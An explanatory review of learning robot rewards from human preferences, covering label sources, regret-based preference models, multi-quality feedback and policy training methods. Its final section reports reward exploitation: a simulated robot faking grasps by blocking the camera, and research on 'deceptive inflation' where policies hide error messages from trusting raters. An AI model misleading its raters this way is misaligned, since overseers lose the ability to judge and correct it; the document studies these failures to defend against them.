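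Yuan and colleagues did so on a large scale. They used offline reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns from a fixed file of recorded movement and never acts during training. The reward model scores every step in the file, and a standard algorithm then trains a policy on the scored file. The table shows the policies' average scores on nine files of simulated walking, hopping and running, for three algorithms (IQL, CQL and TD3BC) and two kinds of reward model. A random policy scores 0 and an expert 100.

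| Algorithm | How the reward model scores a step | Scripted labels | Crowd labels | Task's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | On its own | 73.7 | 73.3 | 81.6 |
| IQL | In the context of the clip | 69.9 | 69.1 | 81.6 |
| CQL | On its own | 50.9 | 50.1 | 78.3 |
| CQL | In the context of the clip | 52.1 | 55.7 | 78.3 |
| TD3BC | On its own | 74.8 | 51.9 | 76.5 |
| TD3BC | In the context of the clip | 63.3 | 71.8 | 76.5 |

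On average, IQL scores about the same with human labels as with scripted ones. With human labels, TD3BC scores 23 points lower under one reward model and 8 points higher under the other. The differences can be larger on a single dataset. On one hopping dataset, replacing scripted labels with crowd labels lowered IQL's score from 64 to 23 under one reward model but raised it from 70 to 87 under the simpler one. Each score averages only three runs, so some of this variation is noise. Still, a method that works with scripted labels can clearly fail with human ones, and the average over many tasks may not show it.

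Yuan and colleagues report that crowd labels consistently beat scripted ones on five Atari games, with 2,000 comparisons each. The averages were higher in every game, but on Boxing, Enduro and Pong the differences were well within the variation between runs. The difference was clear on Breakout, where training on crowd labels scored 33.5 and training on scripted labels scored 3.0, although training on the real score reached 79.9. On Qbert, crowd labels led to 11,302 points, about the same as the real score (11,013) and more than scripted labels (8,171). This seems to reverse the 2017 failure, but the task was easier because the policy learned from recorded games, so the reward only had to distinguish better from worse play in those recordings.

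Policies trained on crowd labels succeeded at the left turn in the driving simulator 70% of the time, compared with 52% for those trained on scripted labels and 53% for those trained on a hand-written reward with eight terms. Yuan and colleagues suggest that scripted labelers are short-sighted because they count only the reward inside the clip, while people consider the wider situation.

Smaller studies also find that results differ between scripted and human labels. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two on seven datasets, with four people from outside robotics labelling the robot-arm tasks. The average score was 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human labels. Most of the drop came from two walking datasets, one of which fell from 108.1 to 90.8. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without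 Reward Modeling* (2023), one of the methods compared did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones, and the paper advises against treating the two as interchangeable.

All these scores come from the benchmark's own reward function. If people prefer a gait that the function scores too low, a policy that learned exactly what they wanted loses points. The experiments can therefore show that human labels are good enough to train a walking robot, but not which of two policies people would prefer.

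### What a comparison measures

Yuan and colleagues' remark about short-sighted teachers bears on a deeper disagreement about what raters are comparing when they choose between two clips. Turning their choices into a reward requires an assumption about this. The usual one, from 2017, is that the rater adds up the reward over each clip, counting every moment equally, and tends to choose the clip with the higher total.

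Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, object that people don't watch videos like that. An earlier event changes how a viewer sees a later one, and a striking moment counts for more than a dull one. Their reward model therefore scores each step in light of everything that came before it in the clip, and gives each step a weight that depends on the whole clip:

clip's score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

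If all the weights are 1 and each reward depends only on its own step, this is the usual sum. Kim and colleagues trained both versions on the same human comparisons, used IQL to train the policies and averaged the scores over eight runs. In mazes that a four-legged robot had to cross, the weighted model scored 49.4 and the usual one 20.2, while training on the true reward scored 58.8. The weighted model also scored higher on hopping and walking (83.7 against 62.4), but the difference was small on robot-arm tasks (74.7 against 72.8).

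These large gains did not reappear when Yuan and colleagues tried a similar reward model with the same algorithm and their own crowd labels. The two versions scored 56.1 and 55.9 in the mazes, and the usual version scored higher on the walking, hopping and running files, as the table shows. Kim and colleagues may have compared against a weaker version of the usual model, or their labels may have suited the weighted one, but nobody has established which.

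A more radical proposal gives up the idea that raters add up what happens in the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge how well the robot acted given the situation it was in. They measure this by regret, the amount by which the behaviour falls short of the best available. Write V for the total reward that the best possible policy would still collect from a given state onwards. If actions have predictable results, then

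regret = V(first state) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(last state))

and the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference in regret in place of the difference in summed reward:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret of B − regret of A)))

Suppose a robot loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal. Two clips start five steps from the goal and last three steps each. In clip A the robot walks towards the goal and stops two steps short of it. In clip B it walks the other way and finishes eight steps from the goal. The robot loses 3 points in each clip, so the summed-reward model gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred. The regret model also uses V, the best total the robot could still get from its position. V is −5 at the start of both clips, −2 at the end of A and −8 at the end of B. The regret of A is −5 − (−3 − 2) = 0, because every step took the robot closer to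 the goal. The regret of B is −5 − (−3 − 8) = 6, for three wasted steps and three more to undo them. The regret model gives A a 99.8% chance of being preferred, which is surely closer to what people would say.

The two models can also rank the same two clips in opposite orders. Knox and colleagues describe a car speeding toward a brick wall, in a clip that stops just before the crash, and another car that avoids a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because it ends before any penalty, but the second has the lower regret. The models also treat luck differently. A winning lottery ticket has a high reward, but buying it was still a bad decision, and the regret model assumes that raters judge the decision.

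The problem mostly does not arise with written answers. InstructGPT's raters compared complete answers to the same prompt. The two preference models make identical predictions when both trajectories start in the same state and run to the end, and actions have predictable results, because V(first state) is then the same for both and no reward remains to be collected afterwards. Robot clips usually start in different situations and stop partway through, so the models' predictions differ. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that researchers can derive the main method of training language models from either preference model.

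Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited comparisons from raters who judge by regret are enough to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. Comparisons from raters who judge by summed reward do not guarantee this, for instance when episodes can differ in length. If the robot that loses a point per step is given two extra points per step, it gains one instead. The totals for clips of equal length all rise by the same amount, so every comparison comes out as before and the loss is the same for both rewards. But the robot does best under the first reward by hurrying to the goal, and under the second by staying away, because it stops gaining points when it arrives. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem because they had removed episodes of varying length from their tasks for another reason.

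The evidence from people comes from a grid world, a simple simulated map on which a player moves from square to square. Knox and colleagues collected human preferences between short clips and found that regret predicted them better than summed reward did. Reward functions learned under the regret model also tended to produce better policies, whether the preferences were human or synthetic. These results support the regret model in a setting where anyone can see the best route. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the model assumes raters recognize the best behaviour when they see it. That becomes less likely as the task demands more expertise, and few people know how fast a given gripper could safely fold a shirt.

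Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the question is worded. Under the 2017 instructions, contractors had to judge outcomes, by picking the clip "in which better things happen" and considering only events they saw. For the games, they also had to ignore how the player got into its situation. Their answers probably fit the summed-reward model better than unguided answers would. The tasks also included ones like running to the right, where most of the progress is visible within the clip and the two models seldom disagree.

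*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when raters judge by regret but the researcher fits the summed-reward formula, a mismatch its authors think is common. For each step, the reward model then learns the optimal advantage, which measures how far the action falls short of the best one available. Training then uses this number as a reward.

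Most researchers still use summed reward because, according to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, it is simpler and much existing work builds on it. Calculating regret requires V, which depends on the reward function being learned and so changes with every update. Summed reward loses little for whole attempts from a common starting point, but the grid-world evidence and the arithmetic both support using regret for short clips from the middle of a task with a distant goal.

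### Better in which respect?

Both models assume that a rater judges on a single scale. A robot might serve toast with its fingers in one attempt, which is unhygienic, and in another use a spatula but drop the toast. A rater asked which attempt is better overall must weigh hygiene against success, and another rater, or the same one an hour later, may weigh them differently. The reward model receives only the rater's choice, so it has to treat the disagreement as noise.

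One remedy is to ask about each quality separately, though someone has to list the qualities first. Yuan and colleagues had annotators compare clips of a simulated walker on five attributes: speed, stride, which leg it favoured, torso height and how human it looked. The resulting policy could change its speed and posture on request.

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let annotators choose which qualities to judge. An annotator watches two complete attempts side by side, types the names of the qualities that seem to matter, and says for each one which attempt was better or that they were equal. The reward model is a vision-language model that takes the video and the name of a quality and returns a score for that quality. It learns with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, applied to one quality at a time. Because the names are ordinary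 text, what the model learns about "fast" can also apply to "speed".

The policy trains on a separate score for each quality. These scores are written into the robot's instruction for each recorded attempt, so the policy learns what an attempt with a high hygiene score and a low speed score looks like. At run time, the user asks for high scores on the qualities that matter.

For the toast task, Torne and colleagues collected 1,477 labels for 295 pairs, about five per pair, under 41 names. The names fall into six topics, three of which (plating quality, hygiene and speed) each came up almost once per pair on average. Annotators evidently judged almost every pair on the same few criteria and mostly varied the wording. Their criteria did shift as the robot improved. When the task was folding shorts, early labels concerned whether the robot made each fold at all, and later ones concerned wrinkles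 and alignment.

Asking several questions about each pair of videos produced labels about 1.85 times as fast as asking only for an overall preference, because people watched each pair once for all the questions. Collecting five labels would still take nearly three times as long per pair as collecting one.

Torne and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm, with 20 attempts per method on each task. The table compares its success rates with those of two alternatives. The first collects one overall preference per pair but compares more pairs, to bring its number of labels closer to the new method's. The second uses no preferences and imitates the demonstrations and the robot's own successful attempts.

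| Task | Named qualities | One overall preference | Imitation of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Plate toast | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Fold shorts | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Put a cube in the requested bowl | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | 75% | 34% | 37% |

The new method's average is 38 points above that of imitation, the next best method. Overall preferences did no better than imitation, despite the human effort they took. On the toast task, the new method succeeded 14 times and overall preferences twice, a difference that is hard to attribute to luck. On the shorts, the new method's lead of 11 to 6 could be luck, and the researchers could not fully match the number of labels. The cube task favours the new method by design. The requested bowl changes from one attempt to the next, so "better overall" has no stable meaning, and a policy trained on it cannot be told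 which bowl to use. Without that task, the new method still leads imitation by about 33 points.

The results are weaker evidence for letting people choose their own criteria. Annotators chose the criteria freely for the toast, but the researchers fixed them in advance for the table, the shorts and the cube. Most of the gain is therefore evidence for asking several questions instead of one, regardless of who writes them.

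A simulated task suggests that even this advantage depends on the circumstances. The robot had to put a piece of bread and then a can into the right boxes without dropping either. The new method succeeded 84% of the time, with a standard error of 9 points over three training runs. Single preferences reached 79%, with an error of 6 points, once they had as many labels, so the two are indistinguishable. This task has one clear standard of success, and an annotator who compares two attempts overall has little to trade off. (The imitation baseline managed only 9%, so preferences of either kind were worth having.)

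In a second simulated task, the robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, but its demonstrations contained fast movements only to the left-hand peg. The new method treated speed and choice of peg as separate qualities, combined them, and placed the nut on the right-hand peg faster than any demonstration had. Policies trained on overall preferences also put it on the correct peg 95% of the time, but took about 390 time steps, compared with 253 for the new method.

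Annotators can't judge a quality that the video doesn't show, whatever it is called. Torne and colleagues' annotators could compare attempts for smoothness or visible damage, but they could not see the force on a plate, just as the raters in 2017 could not see torque. People wearing a powered exoskeleton can feel forces that no camera records, because the robot moves their own legs. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2020), Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues had wearers compare gaits they had just walked in and suggest changes, then used the answers to adjust the gait for comfort. Such comparisons are slow because the wearer has to walk in one gait while remembering another.

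## From a learned reward to a working robot policy

PPO, the algorithm that trained InstructGPT against its reward model, needs a steady supply of new rollouts. It uses the policy's current outputs to estimate which small change to the policy would raise the reward, and that estimate becomes unreliable once the policy changes. Simulators can supply these rollouts because they run many copies of the robot at once and reset the scene instantly.

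### The cost of practice on hardware

Real robots can't supply rollouts at that rate. Torne and colleagues consider PPO too data-inefficient for real robots, and *Physical AI* (2026), a review, adds that PPO training is hard to keep stable with large vision-language-action models. Methods that reuse old data also need a lot of data. QT-Opt, an early reinforcement learning system for grasping objects, used more than 580,000 real grasps, according to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026).

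Besides taking time, training on a real robot requires somebody to reset the scene after each attempt, wears down joints and grippers, and for some tasks uses up materials. For example, 200 practice strokes with a peeling knife take about 33 potatoes. PPO also improves a policy by trying variations on what it already does, and many of them are worse. A worse movement with a knife can break the tool or hurt somebody, a risk that doesn't arise when a language model tries a worse sentence.

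In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) also point out a mathematical obstacle. Many newer robot policies use diffusion or flow matching, which start from random noise and refine it into a movement over several steps. These policies can't easily calculate how probable the resulting movement was, and both PPO and the KL penalty need that probability.

Researchers usually handle these problems by working in batches. The robot makes some attempts, the researchers retrain the policy offline on everything recorded so far, and they test it before the next batch. A learned simulator can add simulated attempts, but *Physical AI* warns that a policy may exploit the simulator's errors, so simulation cannot replace measurements on the real robot.

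Offline training can use the result behind DPO to turn scores into better behaviour. Under a KL penalty, the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β). If the recordings show what the starting policy tends to do, researchers can approximate the best policy without moving the robot, by training a policy to copy the recordings with each one weighted by exp(r/β).

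### Copying the better recordings

This method is reward-weighted imitation, which Netflix also uses for recommendations. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Peel with a Knife*, used it to improve a robot arm that peels fruit and vegetables. A vegetable peeler fixes the blade's depth and angle, but with a plain knife the robot must control both. A good peel must be thin, long and even, so no single measurement captures it.

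The team first trained a base policy by imitation. A person steered the arm with a 3D mouse and recorded 50 strokes on cucumbers, 150 on apples and 200 on potatoes. The policy learned to reproduce these movements from camera images, depth and the force on the knife. It sends ten commands a second, while a separate controller running at 500 steps a second keeps the blade in stable contact with the skin.

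One expert then labelled the recordings. For each short segment, the expert put the thickness of the peel into one of six categories, and for each whole stroke gave an overall score from 0 to 9, where 3 means too short and 9 means long and thin. Fixed tables turned the labels into numbers between 0 and 1. On apples, a segment of the intended thickness earns 1.0, a thick one 0.3 and an excessively thick one 0. The reward for apples combines the two labels:

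r = 0.85 × thickness value + 0.15 × overall value

For potatoes, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If the thickness value is below 0.1, it becomes the whole reward, so a good overall score can't make up for a gouge in the flesh.

These labels are ratings against a rubric, not comparisons, so Lin and colleagues trained the reward model to predict r directly, without the Bradley-Terry formula. On recordings held out of training, the model put more than 90% of pairs in the same order as the expert's labels. This result shows that a model can learn one person's rubric, but not whether a second cook would have given the same scores.

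To improve the policy, the researchers left the base policy unchanged and trained a small second network to correct its commands. At each moment of a recording, the target for the correction is the difference between what the person did and what the base policy would have done. Each moment counts in proportion to its weight:

weight = exp(βr) / average of exp(βr) over the data

Another penalty keeps the corrections small. In this formula, β multiplies the reward instead of dividing it, so a larger β makes training more selective.

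Suppose the reward model correctly scores two moments from peeling an apple. In one, the peel has the intended thickness and the whole stroke is long and thin, so r = 1.0. In the other, the peel is thick (scored 0.3) and the stroke is long but thick (scored 0.8), so r = 0.85 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.375. Lin and colleagues do not report their β. If it were 2, exp(βr) would be 7.39 and 2.12. With only these two moments in the data, the weights would be 1.55 and 0.45, so the better moment would count about 3.5 times as much. If β were 5, the weights would be 1.92 and 0.08, and the worse moment would have almost no effect on training.

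The table gives success rates over five attempts, with the average overall score in brackets. A success is a score above 3.

| Policy | Apples | Potatoes |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy alone | 60% (3.8) | 80% (5.9) |
| With corrections, both kinds of label | 100% (7.1) | 100% (7.3) |
| With corrections, thickness labels only | 40% (3.8) | 60% (4.0) |
| With corrections, overall scores only | 0% (1.4) | 60% (4.4) |
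| Fine-tuned only on the highest-scoring moments, without weights | 0% (1.0) | 80% (5.2) |
| Base policy retrained directly, without a correction network | 0% (1.2) | 40% (3.0) |

Lin and colleagues report an improvement of up to 40%. This figure comes from apples, where the success rate rose from 60% to 100%, or from three successes in five attempts to five in five. The 95% confidence intervals are 23–88% for the base policy and 57–100% for the corrected one. If the two policies were equally good, there would still be a 22% chance that both failures in the ten attempts came from the base policy. The average scores also rose, which makes a real improvement more plausible, but they come from the same rubric that defined the reward.

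None of the alternatives in the other rows beat the base policy, and several made it much worse. On apples, the correction network succeeded five times out of five and direct retraining never did, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. Lin and colleagues think the fixed base policy preserves contact skills that the robot could not relearn from a few hundred strokes. The KL penalty plays a similar role in language models, but here the protection comes from the structure of the policy. No reported comparison trains the same correction network with equal weights, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the expert's scores and how much from a second round of imitation.

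Unlike a rater watching a walking robot, the expert was judging the effect of a force that nobody can see. The expert could judge the peel by eye, and training connected that judgment to the force on the blade, which the policy has a sensor for.

### Putting the score into the policy's input

Weighted imitation makes little use of poor attempts, which are common in a robot's own practice. Amin and colleagues object that it discards or strongly discounts much of the data. A reward-conditioned policy keeps all the attempts. It learns by ordinary imitation, but with each recording's score as an extra input, and at run time the operator sets that input to a high score.

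Torne and colleagues used this method for their named qualities. They acknowledge that the requested score must be chosen carefully, because the robot behaves like an average recording if the score is too low and has no training to guide it if the score is far above anything in the data. They therefore expressed each score in standard deviations from the average.

Weighted imitation, using a reward model trained on the same kind of preferences, succeeded 18% of the time on the simulated task with the bread and the can, compared with 84% for the conditioned policy. The comparison changes two things at once, because the weighted version first merged the separate qualities into one number. Even so, it shows that turning a good reward model into a policy can lose most of the benefit.

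### Training the policy on preferences directly

Both methods need a score for every recording. A preference loss instead trains the policy on comparisons without scores, as DPO does for language models. However, DPO requires both answers to have the same prompt so that the terms that depend only on the prompt cancel. The corresponding terms for two robot clips do not cancel if the clips begin in different situations.

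*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) solves this with the regret model. A clip's regret, with its sign reversed, is the sum of the optimal advantages of its actions. Each advantage compares an action with the best one in the same state, so it doesn't matter that two clips start in different places. (The full version gives later steps slightly less weight, as *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) sets out.)

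The method then borrows a result from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied as well as for doing the task. In that setting, the advantage of an action equals a constant α times the logarithm of the probability that the best policy gives it. The policy's own probabilities can therefore stand in for the advantages:

clip's score = α × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

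where p₁ is the probability that the policy gives to the first recorded action in the situation where it occurred, and so on. The Bradley-Terry formula and its loss apply to these scores as before. Suppose α is 0.1 and, at each of ten steps, the policy gives the action in clip A twice the probability that it gives the matching action in clip B. The scores differ by 0.1 × 10 × ln 2, or 0.69, and the formula gives A a 67% chance of being preferred. If people did prefer A, training makes the actions in A more probable relative to those in B.

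Like DPO, the method needs no reward model and no rollouts, but it learns only from labeled pairs. A reward model trained on a few hundred comparisons, by contrast, can score thousands of recordings that nobody has compared. The method's loss also requires action probabilities, which diffusion and flow-matching policies don't readily provide.

*GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applies a preference loss to OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model. OpenVLA produces movements as a series of tokens, like words, so it gives probabilities for its actions. *GRAPE* compares whole attempts that begin from the same starting state, so the normalizing term cancels as it does in DPO. The loss is otherwise the same as DPO's, with each attempt scored by summing, over all its steps, the logarithm of the ratio between the new policy's probability for the action and the starting policy's.

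No person compared the attempts. Zhang and colleagues considered human labelling too slow and costly, and built the preferences from three ingredients:

- a cost for each stage of the task, such as the distance between gripper and object or a collision, which a language model wrote as code
- the probability that the policy itself gave to the attempt
- whether the attempt succeeded

They added these up with fixed weights, ranked the attempts at each task, and paired the best few with the worst few. They then trained the policy on the pairs, collected new attempts with the improved policy, and repeated the process. The method therefore needs rollouts, but it collects them in batches.

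In real-robot tests covering 30 tasks, many with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds or instructions, the resulting policy succeeded 50.3% of the time. OpenVLA trained by imitation alone on the same data reached 32.3%, and a version of DPO that compared single steps reached 39.3%. Judging whole attempts seems to help because it is rarely possible to tell from a single step whether it contributed to success.

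Zhang and colleagues then removed the ingredients one at a time in simulation. The success rate was 43.1% with the full ranking and 34.4% without the success label, a larger drop than from removing either of the other ingredients. Pairing a random success with a random failure, and ignoring the finer ranking, gave only 34.6%. The success label was the most valuable single piece of information, but the differences among the successes and among the failures added about as much.

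They could also steer the robot's style by making the cost code stricter about collisions or path length. The table shows the results on the real robot.

| Training | Collision rate | Average number of steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.3% | 142 | 34.6% |
| Preferences for completing the task | 38.6% | 132 | 58.5% |
| Preferences for safety | 29.8% | 146 | 54.3% |
| Preferences for efficiency | 58.5% | 126 | 51.7% |

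Each version did best on the quality it was trained for but succeeded somewhat less often. The efficient version collided more often than the imitator, as one would expect from a ranking that gives collisions little weight. These results support preference losses as a training method, but they provide little evidence about human preferences, because a program produced every ranking using qualities it could measure.

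### Learning from success, time and corrections

Success labels may be informative enough that a robot needs little else. The strongest evidence for this comes from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, whose RECAP method uses no comparisons. RECAP trains a vision-language-action model called π*0.6 to fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso.

*π*0.6* (2025), a company account from Physical Intelligence, explains why imitation alone had not been reliable enough. A robot that makes a small mistake, such as a slightly crooked grasp, ends up in a situation that its training data hardly covers. It is then more likely to make a bigger mistake, and the errors compound. Practice exposes the policy to its own mistakes, but copying that practice would teach it to repeat them, so training has to separate the good actions from the bad.

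RECAP does so with a very plain reward. Each step costs one point, a successful finish costs nothing more, and a failure costs a large fixed penalty. A second network, the value function, learns to predict the remaining total from what the cameras show. For an attempt that will succeed, this total is just the number of steps left, with a minus sign. The advantage of an action then follows from the change in the prediction:

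advantage = (rewards over the next N steps + value afterwards) − value before

Suppose the value function predicts that 100 steps remain. If the robot works for 50 steps and the prediction is then 30, the advantage is (−50 − 30) + 100 = 20, because the robot is 20 steps ahead of schedule. If it fumbles during those 50 steps and the prediction is then 90, the advantage is (−50 − 90) + 100 = −40. The advantage also helps identify which action caused a failure. When a robot picks up the coffee holder of an espresso machine at the wrong angle, the failure comes later, as it tries to insert the holder, but a good value function already drops at the grasp.

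The team used these numbers to condition the policy. Each recorded action carries the text "Advantage: positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, and at run time it always receives the positive label. After each batch of practice, training restarts from the original pretrained model to keep the policy from drifting over several rounds.

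People judge whether each attempt succeeded, and in some attempts an operator takes control when the robot goes wrong and shows it how to recover. RECAP labels all these corrections as positive. Amin and colleagues don't expect corrections to be enough, since taking over interrupts the robot, operators vary in skill, and the robot learns little about speed from a correction. They use corrections mainly to address large mistakes.

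Four robots practiced on T-shirts and shorts in two rounds, collecting 300 attempts without corrections in each. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and the number of items folded per hour rose by 50% over the two. Boxes required more attempts, with 600 unaided and 360 with corrections in each round. One round would have taken 160 robot-hours if every attempt had lasted the ten minutes that the tests allowed. Box output fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. On espresso and a more varied mix of laundry, practice more than doubled output per hour and roughly halved failures. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break.

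Amin and colleagues also trained policies on the same laundry recordings with weighted imitation and with a form of PPO. Both folded far less laundry per hour. Weighted imitation reached a reasonable success rate but made the robot slow, and PPO was stable only with very small updates. The test is fair to weighted imitation but harder on PPO, which normally learns from fresh rollouts and here had to learn from old ones.

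In a final experiment relevant to style, the team wanted one particular T-shirt folded with its collar centred and facing up, and laid it out in a way that often made the earlier policy fail. They counted a fold as successful only if the collar was right, and ran two rounds of 600 attempts with no corrections or new demonstrations. The policy then succeeded 97% of the time. Teaching a robot a preference does not require comparisons if someone can state the preference in one sentence and check it at a glance.

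RECAP still relies on human judgment, but it does not require people to judge which of two attempts is better. In the evaluations, raters score each attempt on several measures of quality, and the team combines these scores into a single label of success or failure. People also still reset the scene.

### Where preferences add most

Comparisons should help most where quality, care or style matters and nobody can write a check for it. Results from a table-setting task fit this. Policies that learned only from success put the plates in the right places but often dropped them instead of setting them down. According to Torne and colleagues, rewarding only perfect attempts gave too little signal, and rewarding imperfect ones reinforced the careless handling. Training on comparisons of named qualities worked much better on this task, but training on a single overall preference did no better than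 imitating successes when averaged over the four real-robot tasks.

The results are less clear on the simulated tasks, where Torne and colleagues also tested a version of RECAP's method that conditions the policy on success and elapsed time. The table compares this version with learning from one overall preference per pair, using the larger number of labels.

| Simulated task | Success and time | One overall preference |
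|---|---|---|
| Put bread and can in the right boxes, in order | 17% | 79% |
| Put a nut on the right-hand peg | 89% | 95% |
| Steps needed for the nut | 356 | 392 |

The two kinds of feedback performed about equally on the nut task, where most attempts succeed. Preferences did far better on the task with the bread and the can, even though a program could check success there perfectly well. Few of the recorded attempts at that task fully succeed, so success labels mark almost all of them as failures, whereas a comparison can distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. The experiment used a small policy trained from scratch, without operator corrections, so the 17% doesn't show how well RECAP would work with a large pretrained model. No one has yet compared the two approaches on a real robot.

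Comparisons therefore also help when success is easy to check but rare. They need not come from a person, since Robometer and GRAPE's cost functions can automatically rank two failed attempts by how far each got. A better starting policy removes the problem, because more of its attempts succeed.

Quality and care are harder to automate, and evidence from human comparisons is still limited for them. The peeling robot learned from one expert's ratings, GRAPE from a program's rankings and RECAP from success labels. Among these real-robot results, only those of Torne and colleagues used people's comparisons of attempts. Lin and colleagues suggest that rankings might improve on their ratings, but have not tried them. For a task like peeling, a careful rubric from one expert may work as well as comparisons if the expert can say in advance what a good peel looks like.

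## How robots exploit learned rewards

A robot policy can earn a high learned reward for bad behaviour in two ways. It can do something that looks good to the raters but isn't, so that the reward model learns their mistaken judgment. Or it can do something that no rater has seen and that the reward model scores too highly. Showing the finished behaviour to a rater usually reveals which has happened, because a misled rater still approves, whereas behaviour that exploits an error in the reward model tends to look absurd at once. New answers from raters can fix only the second problem, since in the first the raters keep making the same mistake.

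### Behaviour that misleads the rater

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the best-known case, from a project with DeepMind. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp objects, but the policy learned to place the robot's hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

Training can produce this behaviour without any intention to deceive. Some positions the policy tried happened to look like a grasp on a flat screen. Raters preferred those clips, so training made such positions more common. Placing the hand between the camera and the object is also much easier than closing it around the object. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by trained systems, attributes the failure to the single camera angle.

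The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth. OpenAI presents this as a fix, but does not report how often the robot had faked a grasp or how well it grasped afterwards. Someone also had to notice the trick first. Collecting new comparisons throughout training did not prevent the trick, since each round gave raters more convincing pictures to approve.

### Feedback from a partial view

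Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when the policy has access to the whole situation and the rater sees only part of it. In their model, the rater watches a recording, forms a belief about what really happened, and values the recording accordingly:

apparent value = sum over everything that may have happened of (rater's probability for it × its true value)

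The rater then chooses between two recordings with Bradley-Terry probabilities based on their apparent values. A reward model fitted to these choices learns the apparent value, because the standard method assumes that the rater saw everything. Training then optimizes the policy for the apparent value instead of the true one.

The overestimation error of a run is the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which its true value exceeds its apparent value, or zero. Lang and colleagues average these errors over many runs and compare the learned policy with the one that is truly best. They define two failures:

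- deceptive inflation, where the learned policy has a higher overestimation error and a higher apparent value than the best policy
- overjustification, where it has a lower underestimation error and a lower true value than the best policy

The feigned grasp is an example of deceptive inflation. Overjustification is less obviously a problem because it leaves the rater better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

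A robot gripper trying to pick up a cup can illustrate both failures. Suppose holding the cup is worth 10 points and standing in front of it is worth nothing, but the two look the same on camera. A real attempt to grasp the cup succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise the cup visibly falls over, which is also worth nothing. After each attempt, the robot can turn its wrist to show whether it has the cup, but this takes time, which subtracts 3 points. A trusting rater assumes that anything that looks like a grasp is one, while a sceptical rater gives it a 40% chance of being one.

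| Behaviour | True value | Value to the trusting rater | Value to the sceptical rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp the cup | 9 | 9 | 3.6 |
| Stand in front of the cup | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Grasp the cup and show it | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The trusting rater's answers train the robot to fake the grasp, which is deceptive inflation. The sceptical rater's answers train it to show the cup every time, which is overjustification, because the robot gives up 3 points of true value to avoid a low opinion from the rater. The plain grasp is the best behaviour, but it would not get the highest rating at any level of trust, because a successful plain grasp produces the same picture as a fake one, and the fake never drops the cup.

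Lang and colleagues prove that this is general. If the same events always produce the same recording, and the policy with the highest apparent value has a lower true value than the best policy, the learned policy must show at least one of the two failures. The learned policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best policy, so its apparent value minus its true value is larger. That difference equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error, so the learned policy must have more overestimation or less underestimation than the best policy. The result also covers DPO and related methods that have no separate reward model, because the mistake is already in the raters' answers.

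Their experiments simulated the rater with a formula and used two toy problems about installing software. The policy hid error messages when the simulated rater was too trusting, and printed unwanted long logs when the rater was too suspicious. It switched between behaviours exactly where the theory predicted in the first problem, and in all but four settings of the second. These results confirm the mathematics but don't show how often robots mislead people.

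If researchers knew what each rater could see and what the rater would conclude from it, they could account for those beliefs when fitting the reward model. In four tests where ordinary training missed the best policy, training with this correction found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. In practice, nobody knows a rater's beliefs that precisely, and beliefs differ from person to person.

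Even knowing the raters' beliefs exactly may not be enough to recover the values they assign. When two states always look the same, only a weighted average of their values can be learned from the raters' answers. The sceptical rater, who sees a 40% chance that the cup is really held, values the picture of a grasp at 4 points. That fits a held cup worth 10 and a fake worth 0, but it also fits a held cup worth 1 and a fake worth 6 (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 6 = 4). If raters never see the cup from another side, no number of comparisons can rule out the second pair of values, which would mean the robot should fake the grasp.

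A second camera is the more direct remedy because it separates the two states. It works only for what a camera can show, so it would expose a feigned grasp but not excessive grip force. The reward model also needs the second view. If it receives only the first camera's images, real and fake grasps will be identical inputs with opposite labels, and it can at best learn the average of those labels. Lang and colleagues mention a cheaper arrangement, in which raters judge a few runs with full information and the rest from an ordinary recording.

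### Where the comparisons run out

A reward model can also fail when every answer it learned from was right. Christiano and colleagues trained an agent to play Pong using a reward model that learned only from comparisons collected at the start of training. A program gave the answers from the game's real score, so there was no rater to mislead. The agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it played long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events over and over.

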